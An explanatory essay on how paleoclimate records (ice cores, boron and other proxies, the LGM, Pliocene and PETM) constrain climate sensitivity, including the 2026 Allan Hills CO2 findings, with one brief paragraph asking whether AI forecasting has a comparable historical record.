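# Paleoclimate records as evidence about climate change, and whether AI has any comparable record

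## Climate sensitivity and why records from before human influence matter

Climate sensitivity is how much the Earth warms when the carbon dioxide in its atmosphere increases. By convention, scientists express it as the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. They estimate it from the physics of clouds and water vapour, computer models, thermometer readings, and paleoclimate records, which are ice, sediments, shells and other old materials that preserve traces of climates from before people took measurements. In *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues judged that doubt about the size of the climate's response was the largest source of uncertainty in temperature projections for this century, at least if emissions stay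 moderate to high.

Climate sensitivity is hard to estimate from the thermometer record alone, which covers a single warming that is still under way. The world warmed by about 1 °C between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, while people raised carbon dioxide by a well-known amount. Dividing the warming by the rise in carbon dioxide would ignore the cooling from aerosols and the planet's delayed response. Aerosols are fine airborne particles, released by burning fuel, that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Forster and colleagues estimate that aerosols had cooled the world by about 0.5 °C by 2019, though the true figure could be as little as 0.2 °C or nearly 1 °C. The ocean has also taken up about 91% of the extra energy the planet has gained since 1971, which slows warming at the surface.

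### The energy balance

A radiative forcing is a change in Earth's energy balance that comes from outside the part of the climate under study, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Extra carbon dioxide is one: less heat escapes to space, so the planet takes in more energy than it gives off. A feedback is a change in the energy balance that happens because the planet has warmed or cooled. (If an effect would occur even with the surface temperature unchanged, it belongs to the forcing.) One equation links the two:

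ΔN = ΔF + λΔT

ΔF is the forcing, ΔT is the change in global temperature, and ΔN is the resulting change in the net flow of energy into the planet at the top of the atmosphere. The feedback parameter, λ, is the change in Earth's net energy gain per degree of warming. It is negative for a stable climate, because a warmer planet loses more heat. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) uses the symbol λ, while Forster and colleagues write α for the same quantity.

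Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) is the eventual global warming from doubling preindustrial carbon dioxide, with ice sheets and vegetation held fixed. "Eventual" means that the energy flows are back in balance. Setting ΔN to zero then gives:

ECS = −ΔF(doubling)/λ

Sherwood and colleagues estimate the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 4.0 W/m² and, from the physics of the individual feedbacks, estimate λ at about −1.3 W/m² per degree. If carbon dioxide doubled overnight, the planet would start with an energy surplus of 4.0 W/m². Each degree of warming would make it shed about 1.3 W/m² more, leaving a surplus of 2.7 W/m² after 1 °C and 1.4 W/m² after 2 °C. The surplus would reach zero at 4.0 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1 °C.

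Feedbacks account for more than half of that. A warmer planet radiates more heat with or without them. If this were the only response, each W/m² of forcing would warm the planet by about 0.3 °C, and a doubling of CO₂ would warm it by only 1.2 °C. The 0.3 °C figure comes from *Making sense of palaeoclimate sensitivity*, a 2012 paper by the PALAEOSENS Project Members, paleoclimate researchers who were trying to agree on common definitions.

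Because λ is in the denominator, equal errors in either direction change the estimated sensitivity by different amounts. If λ is −1.6, the estimate falls from 3.1 to 2.5 °C, but if λ is −1.0, it rises to 4.0 °C. This is part of why scientists have found high sensitivities harder to rule out than low ones.

The same equation shows how uncertain aerosols make estimates of sensitivity. Rearranged for a planet that is still warming, it estimates sensitivity as the forcing from a doubling of CO₂, times the observed warming, divided by (ΔF − ΔN). For the change between 1861–1880 and 2006–2018, Sherwood and colleagues used a warming of 1.03 °C, an increase in the energy imbalance (ΔN) of 0.6 W/m² and a central estimate of forcing (ΔF) of 1.83 W/m², which gives about 3.3 °C per doubling. But the forcing could plausibly have been from about zero to 2.7 W/m², mostly because of the aerosols. At 2.7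 the sensitivity is near 2 °C, and at 1.0 it is above 10 °C. At zero the formula gives no meaningful answer, because the increase in the energy imbalance would exceed the forcing.

There is a further complication, the pattern effect, which is the variation of climate sensitivity with where on Earth the warming is concentrated. Recent warming has followed an uneven pattern that increased low cloud and so held temperatures down, and that pattern may not last. With an allowance for this, Sherwood and colleagues found the thermometer record compatible with sensitivities from 1.9 °C to 20 °C and beyond. (Strictly, they calculated a close relative of ECS, extrapolated from the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In models, ECS averages about 6% higher.)

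The thermometer record is still strong evidence against a sensitivity of 1.5 °C or less, because a degree of warming has already happened under a forcing almost certainly smaller than a doubling of CO2 would produce. But the record doesn't set an upper limit on sensitivity. Forster and colleagues reached the same view, reversing the position of the IPCC's previous report.

Old climates help with both difficulties. In some of them, global temperature changed little for centuries or millennia, so ΔN was close to zero and researchers don't have to estimate how much heat the ocean was still absorbing. They also differed from the preindustrial climate by several degrees, under forcings of several W/m², so an error of 0.5 W/m² matters less. However, researchers must infer both temperature and forcing from proxies, which are measurable properties of old materials, such as the chemistry of a shell.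 Aerosols also remain a source of uncertainty. The air of the last ice age was dustier than today's, and Sherwood and colleagues estimated that the dust contributed about −1 ± 1 W/m². That uncertainty is still much smaller relative to the total forcing, roughly −8 W/m², than the aerosol uncertainty in the thermometer record.

### Fast and slow feedbacks

Some feedbacks act within days or years. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Sea ice and snow retreat and expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds change in height and extent, and Forster and colleagues concluded that on balance they amplify warming and remain the largest source of uncertainty in λ. Other feedbacks take far longer. Ice sheets grow or melt over millennia, and forests and grasslands shift over centuries. The carbon cycle also responds slowly. A long warming or cooling changes how much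 carbon the oceans and land hold, and therefore how much carbon dioxide stays in the air.

Equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) includes fast feedbacks but leaves out changes in ice sheets. The traditional definition also holds vegetation fixed, but Forster and colleagues let it respond, along with several other processes. They found that the effects of these additions roughly cancelled, leaving their central estimate unchanged. Earth system sensitivity is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide once slow changes in ice sheets and vegetation are included. For the Pliocene, Sherwood and colleagues took it to be about one and a half times the fast-feedback sensitivity, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

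When the planet cooled into an ice age, ice spread over northern continents, reflected sunlight and cooled the planet further. This would ordinarily be called a feedback, but analysts estimating ECS from such a period count the ice sheets as a forcing, which Sherwood and colleagues put at about −3.2 W/m². ECS is the response with the ice sheets fixed, so the effect of their growth has to be moved out of λ and into ΔF.

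The PALAEOSENS Project Members' working rule is that a process counts as a forcing if its effect on the energy balance does not change with temperature over the timescale in question, and as a feedback if it does. An ice sheet barely changes over a century or so, so it counts as a forcing on that timescale, but over 50,000 years it changes enough to count as a feedback.

Estimates of climate sensitivity depend heavily on which changes are counted as forcings. For the coldest part of the last ice age, the PALAEOSENS Project Members found 1.97 °C of temperature change per W/m² when they counted only greenhouse gases. With ice sheets added, the figure fell to 0.85, and with vegetation and dust added as well, to 0.58. At the 3.7 W/m² per doubling of CO₂ that they used, those figures correspond to about 7.3, 3.1 and 2.1 °C, all derived from the same cooling. Readers therefore need to know what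 an analyst counted as a forcing before they can draw conclusions about the future from a high "paleoclimate sensitivity".

The boundary of the climate system is partly a matter of convention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science* points out that researchers treat glaciation as internal in some studies and external in others, depending on the question. Similarly, people are part of the biosphere, yet climate scientists usually class their emissions as an external influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* describes this choice as pragmatic, since emissions are easier to feed into a model than to simulate.

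### Before human influence

A climate predates human influence if people had not yet appreciably changed the atmosphere. The last ice age qualifies even though humans lived through it, because they weren't burning coal. Scientists usually start the industrial era at 1750, or use the later 1800s as their baseline because thermometer coverage is better by then.

In *Climate sensitivity, sea level and atmospheric carbon dioxide* (2013), Hansen, Sato and colleagues warned that people may already have affected the climate during the Holocene, the warm interval since the last ice age. If so, a comparison of the ice age with the Holocene includes a slight human influence. Partly for this reason, they also examined the warming that led into the previous warm interval, the Eemian, about 120,000 years ago. They considered that comparison less ambiguous, and it gave a somewhat higher climate sensitivity.

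The argument about sensitivity relies mostly on three episodes. The Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) was the coldest part of the last ice age. The Pliocene, the epoch from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, includes a warm interval that researchers often compare with the near future. The Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM) was a rapid global warming that accompanied a large release of carbon. The approximate values below come from Sherwood and colleagues.

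| Episode | When | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Global temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETM | About 56 million years ago | Large rise, amount uncertain | 4–5 °C warmer than just before |
| Pliocene warm interval | 3.3–3.0 million years ago | 300–400 | About 3 °C warmer than preindustrial |
| LGM | 23,000–19,000 years ago | 190 | About 5 °C colder than preindustrial |
| Preindustrial baseline | 1850 | 284 | – |

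Air bubbles in Antarctic ice provide a continuous record of carbon dioxide for the past 800,000 years, a period that includes the Last Glacial Maximum. The Pliocene and the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum are older, so researchers have to infer carbon dioxide levels as well as temperature, and the uncertainty is larger.

### The size of the response and the cause of recent warming

People often confuse the claim that the climate responds strongly to a forcing with the claim that human emissions caused the warming since the nineteenth century. The two claims need different evidence. Old records can measure the strength of the response, but they cannot settle the cause of recent warming on their own. That depends on which forcings have changed since the nineteenth century, and old records don't contain that information.

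Attribution is the work of dividing a change in climate among its causes. At its simplest, each factor's contribution is its forcing multiplied by the response per unit of forcing, with an allowance for the ocean's delay. Paleoclimate evidence helps narrow the estimate of the response, but the forcings have to come from modern observations of gases, aerosols, volcanoes and the Sun, and from calculations of how these affect radiation. Forster and colleagues estimated that between 1750 and 2019 the Sun and volcanoes together lowered global temperature by about 0.02 °C, while the long-lived greenhouse gases raised it by 1.58 °C. Measurements of the Sun refute the idea that a brightening Sun caused the warming. Ice cores from the LGM can't test that idea, because someone could accept an ECS of 3 °C and still hold it.

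Records of the more recent past help with an earlier step, showing that the change is unusual. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that temperature reconstructions covering the past 1,400 years support the view that the late twentieth century was probably the warmest part of that period. To judge whether a warming exceeds the climate's own fluctuations, however, scientists need to know how large those fluctuations are. The encyclopedia notes that they lack thousands of years of detailed observations, so they take much of that estimate from climate models, which risks circularity.

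The distinction also answers two common objections. The climate did change before there were factories, but large natural swings are, if anything, a reason to expect a large response to a human forcing of the same size. It is also true that carbon dioxide did not start the ice ages. Slow changes in Earth's orbit and tilt did, and greenhouse gases, as Hansen and colleagues describe, then amplified the change. The initial cause matters much less for estimating sensitivity than for explaining the ice ages, because the estimate depends on how much carbon dioxide was in the air at the time, not on what put it there.

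Forecasting advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, is difficult for much the same reason that the thermometer record is hard to interpret. In both cases there is only one instance to study, and it is still under way. A climate scientist who finds the past 170 years ambiguous can turn to the Last Glacial Maximum, the Pliocene and the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum. Is there a record of earlier instances that could similarly help us assess claims about advanced AI? Would human evolution, for example, or the conquest of one society by another, count as one?

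## How ancient carbon dioxide and temperature are measured, and where the measurements conflict

Researchers can directly measure carbon dioxide from the past 800,000 years in air trapped in Antarctic ice. For earlier periods, they have mostly inferred it from the chemistry of shells, leaves and soils, with errors at least ten times as large. In 2026, researchers reported direct measurements from close to the end of the Pliocene. The measured levels were much lower than those needed to explain the temperatures of that time, according to another 2026 study.

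### How ice traps air

Snow on the Antarctic plateau almost never melts. Each year's snowfall buries the last, and the growing weight packs the snow into firn, a granular material partway between snow and ice. Firn is porous, so the air inside it keeps mixing with the atmosphere above. Between about 50 and 120 metres down, the grains press together tightly enough to close the pores, trapping the air in bubbles.

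The bubbles are therefore younger than the ice around them. If a layer of snow takes 3,000 years to sink to the depth where the pores close, its air will be almost 3,000 years younger than its ice. The gap is only a few decades at snowy coastal sites but several thousand years in the dry interior, and it was wider during ice ages, when less snow fell. Researchers therefore have to date the ice and the gas separately. For example, *Multiple carbon cycle mechanisms associated with the glaciation of Marine Isotope Stage 4* matched dust in its ice, and methane in its bubbles, to cores that already had dates. Errors in the gap matter a good deal for determining whether carbon dioxide or Antarctic temperature rose first at the end of an ice age, but much less for estimating climate sensitivity.

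Mixing in the firn also blurs the record. *A small climate-amplifying effect of climate-carbon cycle feedback* notes that ice cores lose the year-to-year variations in carbon dioxide. In the driest places, a single bubble can hold a mix of air spanning a century or more.

Carbon dioxide dissolves in meltwater, so laboratories can't extract it simply by melting the ice. For this reason, Hudak, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), who melted long sticks of ice to measure methane in *Fidelity and stratigraphy of the Antarctic Allan Hills old ice archive*, did not report the carbon dioxide readings from the same instrument. Laboratories usually crush the ice cold instead. A technician puts about 10 grams into a vacuum chamber at −40 °C, breaks it up with needles, freezes the escaping air into a steel tube 10 degrees above absolute zero, then warms the tube and measures the gas. Repeat measurements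 typically differ by about 3 parts per million (ppm). A newer instrument at the University of Bern uses a laser to turn about 15 grams of ice straight into vapour. Fischer, Krauss and colleagues (2026), in *The first millennial-resolution triple greenhouse gas record over the MPT*, report that it measures carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide in a single sample.

The carbon dioxide measurements need a small correction because heavier gases settle towards the bottom of the firn, which enriches the bubbles in carbon dioxide. Nitrogen isotopes (atoms of nitrogen that differ in weight) settle in the same way, so researchers can use them to calculate the size of the effect, which is usually no more than about 2 ppm.

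Yan, Bender and colleagues (2019), in *Two-million-year-old snapshots of atmospheric gases from Antarctic ice*, put the error of measuring carbon dioxide directly from air bubbles in ice at about ±2 ppm, against more than ±20 ppm for indirect methods. The ±2 ppm covers only the measurement itself. Dust and organic matter can react inside the ice and add carbon dioxide to the bubbles, and cores from different sites have disagreed by 5 to 20 ppm.

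### The 800,000-year record

The longest published continuous record comes mainly from ice that the European EPICA project drilled at Dome C in East Antarctica. Over about eight glacial cycles, carbon dioxide moved between about 180 ppm in the coldest parts of the ice ages and about 280 ppm in the warm intervals. It was lower in the warm intervals before about 430,000 years ago, nearer 250 ppm. *Toward a Cenozoic history of atmospheric CO2* (2023), a review by the Cenozoic CO2 Proxy Integration Project consortium, gives the highest value in the record as about 300 ppm.

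Atmospheric carbon dioxide is now above 420 ppm. It rose from 315 ppm in 1958 to 415 ppm in 2021, according to Bauska's (2024) review in the *Encyclopedia of Quaternary Science*. That 63-year rise is as large as the one that accompanied the end of an ice age, which took several thousand years.

Equal rises in ppm are not equal forcings, however. The forcing depends on the ratio between the two levels, and a common approximation is:

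ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/278)

Doubling the concentration of carbon dioxide adds 3.7 W/m² of radiative forcing. The rise from 180 to 280 ppm at the end of an ice age added about 2.4 W/m², and the rise from the preindustrial level of 278 ppm to 420 ppm has added about 2.2 W/m². So people have so far added roughly as much forcing from carbon dioxide as the end of an ice age did, starting from a much warmer climate.

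### Carbon dioxide from shells

To go further back, most researchers rely on the boron in the calcium carbonate shells of foraminifera, which are single-celled sea creatures. They use the boron to estimate how acidic the seawater was, then use the acidity to estimate how much carbon dioxide was dissolved in the water, and then use that amount to estimate how much was in the air.

Dissolved carbon dioxide lowers the pH of seawater. Boron in seawater takes two forms, boric acid and borate, and the share of borate shrinks as pH falls. Boron also has two stable isotopes, and boric acid is richer than borate in the heavier one, boron-11, by about 27 parts per thousand. As borate gets scarcer, the proportion of boron-11 in it falls. Foraminifera take up mainly borate, so a shell that grew in water with a lower pH has a smaller proportion of boron-11.

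In practice, a researcher picks out many shells of one species from a dated layer of mud, cleans and dissolves them, and measures the ratio of the two isotopes. A calibration based on living specimens converts the shell's ratio to that of the borate in the water. The pH is then:

pH = pK − log₁₀[(S − B) ÷ (1.0272 × B + 27.2 − S)]

B is the isotope ratio of the borate and S that of the seawater as a whole, both in parts per thousand relative to a standard. In today's ocean, S is 39.6. The constant pK, about 8.6 in warm surface water, measures how readily boric acid turns into borate. If B is 19.8, the pH is 8.2, and if B is 18.6, the pH is 8.1.

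To calculate carbon dioxide from pH, researchers need a second property of the water, usually its alkalinity (roughly, its capacity to neutralise acid), which they have to estimate from models or other evidence. With alkalinity fixed, a drop of 0.1 in pH means about 30% more carbon dioxide, for example 365 ppm instead of 280. Even an error of 0.2 parts per thousand in the shell measurement, which is good by the field's standards, changes the estimate by about 12 ppm. The estimate also assumes that the surface water was in balance with the air, so researchers avoid places where deep, carbon-rich water wells up, or correct for it.

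The seawater value S is also an assumption. Boron stays in the ocean for more than ten million years, so S can't have changed much since the Pliocene. The assumption is a much bigger concern for the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum.

Boron-based estimates of carbon dioxide agree well with ice-core measurements where the two can be compared. Rae, Nuber and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous CO2 reconstruction across the MPT from boron isotopes*, analysed sediment cores from the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans. They found excellent agreement with the ice record in the younger parts, and close agreement among the three sites.

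At least seven other methods exist for estimating ancient carbon dioxide. Plants tend to grow fewer pores on their leaves when carbon dioxide is plentiful, algae take up carbon isotopes in different proportions, and carbonate lumps in old soils preserve a mixture of carbon from the air and from decay. These methods often disagree. The CenCO2PIP Consortium spent seven years reviewing 6,247 published estimates covering the past 66 million years. It put only 1,673, about 27%, in its most trusted category and judged 44% to be unreliable or out of date. Two soil records could be analysed by both of the usual approaches, and the 95% error ranges of the results mostly did not overlap.

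### Thermometers

Oxygen isotopes are the oldest and most widely used thermometer for past climates. A shell that forms in colder water takes up slightly more of the heavy isotope, oxygen-18, by about 0.2 parts per thousand for each degree. But ice sheets grow from snow that is rich in the light isotope, oxygen-16, so a big ice sheet leaves the whole ocean richer in oxygen-18. Cooling and ice growth therefore both raise the oxygen-18 in shells. At the Last Glacial Maximum, ice growth had raised the ocean's oxygen-18 ratio by about 1 part per thousand, which would look like another 4 or 5 °C of cooling if the ice were not accounted for.

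To separate the two, researchers need a measure of temperature that ice does not affect. Foraminifera also build magnesium into their shells in place of some of the calcium, and they take up about 9% more magnesium for each degree of warming. A common calibration is Mg/Ca = 0.38 × e^(0.09T), with T in °C and the ratio in thousandths. It gives 2.3 at 20 °C and 3.6 at 25 °C.

Other temperature estimates come from organic molecules. Certain algae make alkenones, long carbon chains with two or three double bonds. In warmer water, a larger share of these molecules has only two. That share rises by 0.033 per degree Celsius and reaches its maximum of 1 at about 29 °C, so alkenones cannot show temperatures above that. For hotter climates, researchers use TEX86, an index based on the number of rings in the membrane fats of marine microbes called archaea.

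Ice cores also record temperature. The hydrogen and oxygen isotopes in the ice reflect the temperature where the snow fell. Air bubbles in the ice contain krypton and xenon, two nearly inert gases that dissolve better in cold water. When the ocean cools, it absorbs more of both, but the effect is stronger for xenon, so the ratio of xenon to krypton in the air falls. Unlike a single shell, the ratio in a bubble gives the average temperature of the entire ocean, from surface to floor.

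| Thermometer | Main assumption | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen isotopes in shells | A separate estimate of ice volume is right | About 0.5 °C, or several degrees if the ice estimate is wrong |
| Magnesium/calcium | The seawater's own ratio is known, and the shell hasn't partly dissolved | 1–1.5 °C, more in older shells |
| Alkenones | Ancient algae responded as living ones do | About 1.5 °C |
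| TEX86 | The archaea lived near the surface | 2.5–4 °C |
| Isotopes in the ice itself | The source of the snow and the height of the ice sheet are known | 10–30% of the change |
| Krypton and xenon in bubbles | Air and ocean together hold a constant amount | A few tenths of a degree in good ice |

Averaging many measurements reduces random errors but not shared ones. For example, if the Pliocene ocean had less magnesium relative to calcium than people assume, every Pliocene temperature estimated from magnesium will be too low.

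Researchers are still revising the oxygen isotope record. Köhler and Clark (2026), in *Constraints on Past CO2 and Climate Sensitivity*, describe a newer method that estimates temperature from how heavy isotopes pair up within a shell. It gives warmer deep-ocean temperatures over the past 65 million years than the standard reading of oxygen isotopes does. They suspect that part of the long drift in the oxygen record comes from chemical changes in the shells or the water rather than from climate. Much of the 2026 dispute depends on whether they are right.

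### Old ice in the wrong order

Researchers have tried for decades to explain two shifts in the ice ages. About 2.7 million years ago, large ice sheets began to come and go in the Northern Hemisphere roughly every 40,000 years. Then, between about 1.2 million and 800,000 years ago, the cycle lengthened to about 100,000 years and the cold periods got colder, a change called the Mid-Pleistocene Transition. The pattern of Earth's orbital wobbles had not changed, so a gradual fall in carbon dioxide was an obvious possible cause.

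The ice that could test the idea lies in the Allan Hills, on the edge of the East Antarctic Ice Sheet. *Ice core evidence for atmospheric oxygen decline since the Mid-Pleistocene transition* describes how a rock outcrop and a buried mountain slope obstruct the flowing ice, while steady winds sweep off the snow and wear away the surface. This exposes old blue ice and brings even older ice within reach of a shallow drill. Hudak and colleagues note that people have found ice 6 million years old at a depth of only about 200 metres.

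But the flow has folded and stretched the ice, so deeper ice is not always older. Researchers date it from the argon in its bubbles. Argon-40 leaks slowly out of the Earth as radioactive potassium decays, so older air contains less of it. Yan and colleagues put the error at about 10% of the age, at least for old ice. At 2.7 million years that is 270,000 years either way, or more than six glacial cycles, so nobody can tell whether a sample's air dates from a warm period or a cold one.

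Yan and colleagues reported 37 usable carbon dioxide measurements from before the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, from ice with average ages of about 1.5 and 2 million years. All of their 2.7-million-year-old samples were contaminated. The usable measurements ranged from 214 to 279 ppm. Allowing for the extremes they had probably missed, the team estimated a true range of 204 to 289 ppm. Estimates from boron in shells, covering part of this period, had given average extremes of 234 and 277 ppm, so the two methods roughly agreed.

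The new results, from further cores, appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. Marks-Peterson, Shackleton and colleagues (2026), in *Broadly stable atmospheric CO2 and CH4 levels over the past 3 million years*, found about 250 ppm of carbon dioxide near 2.7 million years ago. They found a decline of only about 20 ppm between 2.9 and 1.2 million years ago, then no change through the Mid-Pleistocene Transition. Methane showed no significant trend at all. (An earlier version of the paper, *Ice cores from the Allan Hills, Antarctica show relatively stable atmospheric CO2*, had put the decline at 25 ppm.)

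The 250 ppm is an average over glacial cycles, because in ice this thin and this old, a sample a few centimetres long can contain a whole cycle or more, and gas has had time to diffuse between the layers. In Allan Hills samples known to be between 400,000 and 800,000 years old, carbon dioxide covers only about 42% of the range in the Dome C core, and the low values of the ice ages are missing. This is partly because much less snow fell at Allan Hills in cold periods, so warm periods take up more of the ice. Hudak and colleagues compared methane, dust and water isotopes with Dome C and found the same bias towards warm climates in two other Allan Hills cores.

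In the deepest ice, where ages overlap with Dome C, the Allan Hills samples average about 5 ppm higher than Dome C does over the same period. This bias is small, and correcting for it would lower the carbon dioxide estimate, so it doesn't suggest that the true level was much higher than 250 ppm. The bias may have been different before the Mid-Pleistocene Transition, though, since nobody knows how snowfall varied there at that time.

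Contamination is a bigger problem in the oldest samples. Near the glacier's bed, microbes have consumed organic matter and added carbon dioxide to the bubbles. That carbon is lighter, which makes a correction possible. If air has a carbon isotope value of −6.5 parts per thousand and the organic matter a value of −29, then:

original CO₂ = measured CO₂ × (measured value + 29) ÷ 22.5

For a hypothetical sample with 500 ppm and a value of −17, the formula gives 267 ppm. If the organic matter's value were −28 instead, the result would be 256 ppm, and if it were −30, the result would be 277 ppm. The uncertainty grows with contamination, reaching about 20% either way in a sample whose value is close to that of the organic matter.

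With this correction, the samples from 2.8 to 3.1 million years ago show carbon dioxide below 300 ppm. Marks Peterson, Shackleton and colleagues (2024), in *Late Pliocene and Early Pleistocene CO2 and CH4 from ice cores*, had claimed only that it was below 350 ppm about 3.1 million years ago. Brook (2026), in *Pleistocene to late Miocene ice core records of climate and atmospheric composition*, reports that a separate check using oxygen gas isotopes supports the low levels, and that uncontaminated ice back to 2.7 million years ago also shows levels below 300 ppm. The evidence for low carbon dioxide therefore depends on the correction only for ice older than 2.7 million years.

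The companion paper, *Global ocean heat content over the past 3 million years* (Shackleton, Hishamunda and colleagues, 2026), measured krypton and xenon in the same ice. It found that the ocean cooled markedly around 2.7 million years ago and held steady from 1.2 million to 800,000 years ago. The cooling coincided with the earlier shift in the ice ages, when carbon dioxide fell slightly. Neither ocean heat nor carbon dioxide changed over the long term during the later shift.

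### The Beyond EPICA core

A continuous core avoids the jumbled layers. Beyond EPICA, the successor to the project at Dome C, has drilled a 2.8-kilometre core of Antarctic ice that reaches back about 1.2 million years. Krauss, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) presented the core's carbon dioxide record at a conference in Vienna in May, in *The first coarse-resolution Beyond EPICA CO2 record covering the Mid-Pleistocene Transition*. They described it as the first ice core data able to capture the swings between cold and warm periods across the transition.

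Cutts (2026), in *Ancient ice core could help explain mysterious shift in Earth's ice ages*, reports that carbon dioxide jumped by 50 ppm within a few thousand years, about 950,000 years ago, and then fell to 170 ppm, the lowest value in any continuous ice core. The low point coincides with the first full 100,000-year cycle. Rae and colleagues had also found notably low carbon dioxide around 900,000 years ago, based on shells.

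Fischer and colleagues say the preliminary results confirm little long-term change across the transition. They attribute the small swings in the Allan Hills record to the way blue ice forms and flows. The results are about what one would expect if the Allan Hills averages are right and the individual cycles have blurred together. Carbon dioxide could still have helped lengthen the ice ages, because its long-term average can stay flat while its levels during cold periods fall. The Beyond EPICA team does not appear to have published the full data by early December 2026, and the core stops well short of the Pliocene in any case.

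### The case for higher carbon dioxide

Köhler and Clark worked backward from new reconstructions of temperature and sea level for the past 4.5 million years to estimate how much carbon dioxide would explain them. In the sea-level reconstruction, the sea fell about as low 2 million years ago as it did at the Last Glacial Maximum, even though the planet was much warmer then. Researchers had long thought that the early ice sheets were modest and grew larger over time.

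They fed both reconstructions into a carbon-cycle model under different assumptions about volcanoes and rock weathering, which gave low, intermediate and high histories of carbon dioxide. For every thousand years, they then compared the temperature with the combined forcing from carbon dioxide and ice sheets. If the planet was warmer than preindustrial while the forcing was negative, or colder while it was positive, something was probably wrong with the combination.

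The signs disagreed 44% of the time with low carbon dioxide, 38% with intermediate levels, and still 32% with high levels (300–450 ppm before 2 million years ago). Köhler and Clark therefore preferred the high history. Their argument depends on the new reconstructions of temperature and sea level. When they repeated the test with the older ones, the order reversed, and the signs disagreed 4% of the time with low carbon dioxide and 32% with high.

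The high history gives a low climate sensitivity. The researchers first divided the temperature change by the forcing from carbon dioxide and ice sheets and got 0.8 °C per W/m², which would be 3.0 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide if each doubling adds 3.7 W/m². They then included other greenhouse gases, vegetation and aerosols by adding 166% to the carbon dioxide forcing. This lowered the result to about 0.5 °C per W/m² and the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) to 1.8–1.9 °C, just under the 2.1–4.0 °C range that other recent work found from the Last Glacial Maximum and the Pliocene.

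The 1.8–1.9 °C estimate is tentative. The 166% comes from the past 800,000 years, but Köhler and Clark applied it to a period five times as long. They also assumed that a W/m² from ice sheets changes global temperature as much as a W/m² from carbon dioxide. If ice sheets are 45% as effective as carbon dioxide, as in one model, ECS rises to 2.3 °C. If they are more effective than carbon dioxide, ECS falls below the original estimate. Köhler and Clark gave no full error range, and they present the result mainly as a sign that the new reconstructions are compatible with current estimates of sensitivity, provided carbon dioxide was high.

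The shell estimates conflict with one another, so they don't resolve the question. Köhler and Clark sorted the existing estimates for 2 to 4 million years ago into a group mostly below 300 ppm and a group mostly above it, with boron data in both. They argue that carbon dioxide can't have varied that much at any one time, so some of the methods or laboratories must have uncorrected errors. The CenCO2PIP Consortium's best estimate drops below 270 ppm by 2.6 million years ago, not far from the Allan Hills result.

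The two sides even disagree about runs of the same carbon-cycle model. In their higher carbon dioxide histories, Köhler and Clark assume that volcanoes once released more of the gas than they do today. The Allan Hills team compared its ice measurements with 18 earlier runs of the model, and the runs in which volcanic output declined over time fitted worst. Köhler and Clark's paper came out a few weeks before the new ice data and used only the earlier Allan Hills measurements.

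### How much depends on the answer

The forcing formula gives +1.6 W/m² relative to preindustrial times for carbon dioxide at 375 ppm (5.35 × ln(375/278)) and −0.6 W/m² at 250 ppm. The difference of 2.2 W/m² is about as large as the forcing from all the carbon dioxide that people have added so far. Carbon dioxide at 375 ppm can explain part of the period's warmth, but at 250 ppm it would have made the planet slightly cooler than in preindustrial times, so the warmth would need another cause.

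There are two reasons not to use the 250 ppm figure directly in an estimate of Pliocene sensitivity. First, it is an average over several glacial cycles, so carbon dioxide was higher in the warm periods. If the full swing was about 86 ppm, as Yan and colleagues estimated for somewhat later cycles, the warm peaks would have reached about 293 ppm, for a forcing of +0.3 W/m². That is closer to 375 ppm but still well below it. Second, the 250 ppm comes from after the warm interval of 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago that researchers use to estimate sensitivity. *Plio-Pleistocene climate sensitivities evaluated using high-resolution CO2 records* (Martínez-Botí, Foster and colleagues, 2015) estimated 350–400 ppm from shells for that interval, so carbon dioxide could have fallen between the two periods.

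The only Allan Hills samples that might overlap with the warm interval are contaminated, and their ages are uncertain by about 300,000 years, so even they might not overlap. If they do, and carbon dioxide really was below 300 ppm, it supplied at most 0.4 W/m² of forcing when the planet was about 3 °C warmer than preindustrial. Attributing all the warmth to carbon dioxide would then imply 27 °C per doubling, which is far too high to be credible. (At 375 ppm, the same crude calculation gives about 7 °C, and most of the excess over the usual estimates disappears after accounting for ice sheets, vegetation and other greenhouse gases.) It would be more reasonable to conclude that something else caused most of the warmth, in which case the Pliocene would be a poor guide to ECS.

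For carbon dioxide levels around 2.7 million years ago, the ice is better evidence than the energy-balance argument because it contains actual air and several checks support it. The ice evidence for the warm interval itself is limited. Sherwood and colleagues' central value of 375 ppm remains reasonable for that interval, though a lower level now looks more likely than it did.

### Why a small change in carbon dioxide doesn't imply a small effect

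Some readers took the Allan Hills results as evidence that carbon dioxide has little to do with climate. GB News' *Greenhouse gases NOT to blame for prehistoric climate change* quoted Toby Young as saying the findings "blow a hole" through the idea that carbon dioxide is responsible for climate change. Young's website, the Daily Sceptic, had covered the research.

If carbon dioxide hardly changed during this period, the period can't show what happens when it changes a lot. A fall from 250 to 230 ppm is a forcing of about −0.45 W/m², which would cool the planet by less than 0.4 °C at an ECS of 3 °C. If the ice measurements are right, the standard sensitivity therefore implies that most of the cooling had other causes. The results count against a particular explanation of the two shifts in the ice ages, but they don't measure sensitivity.

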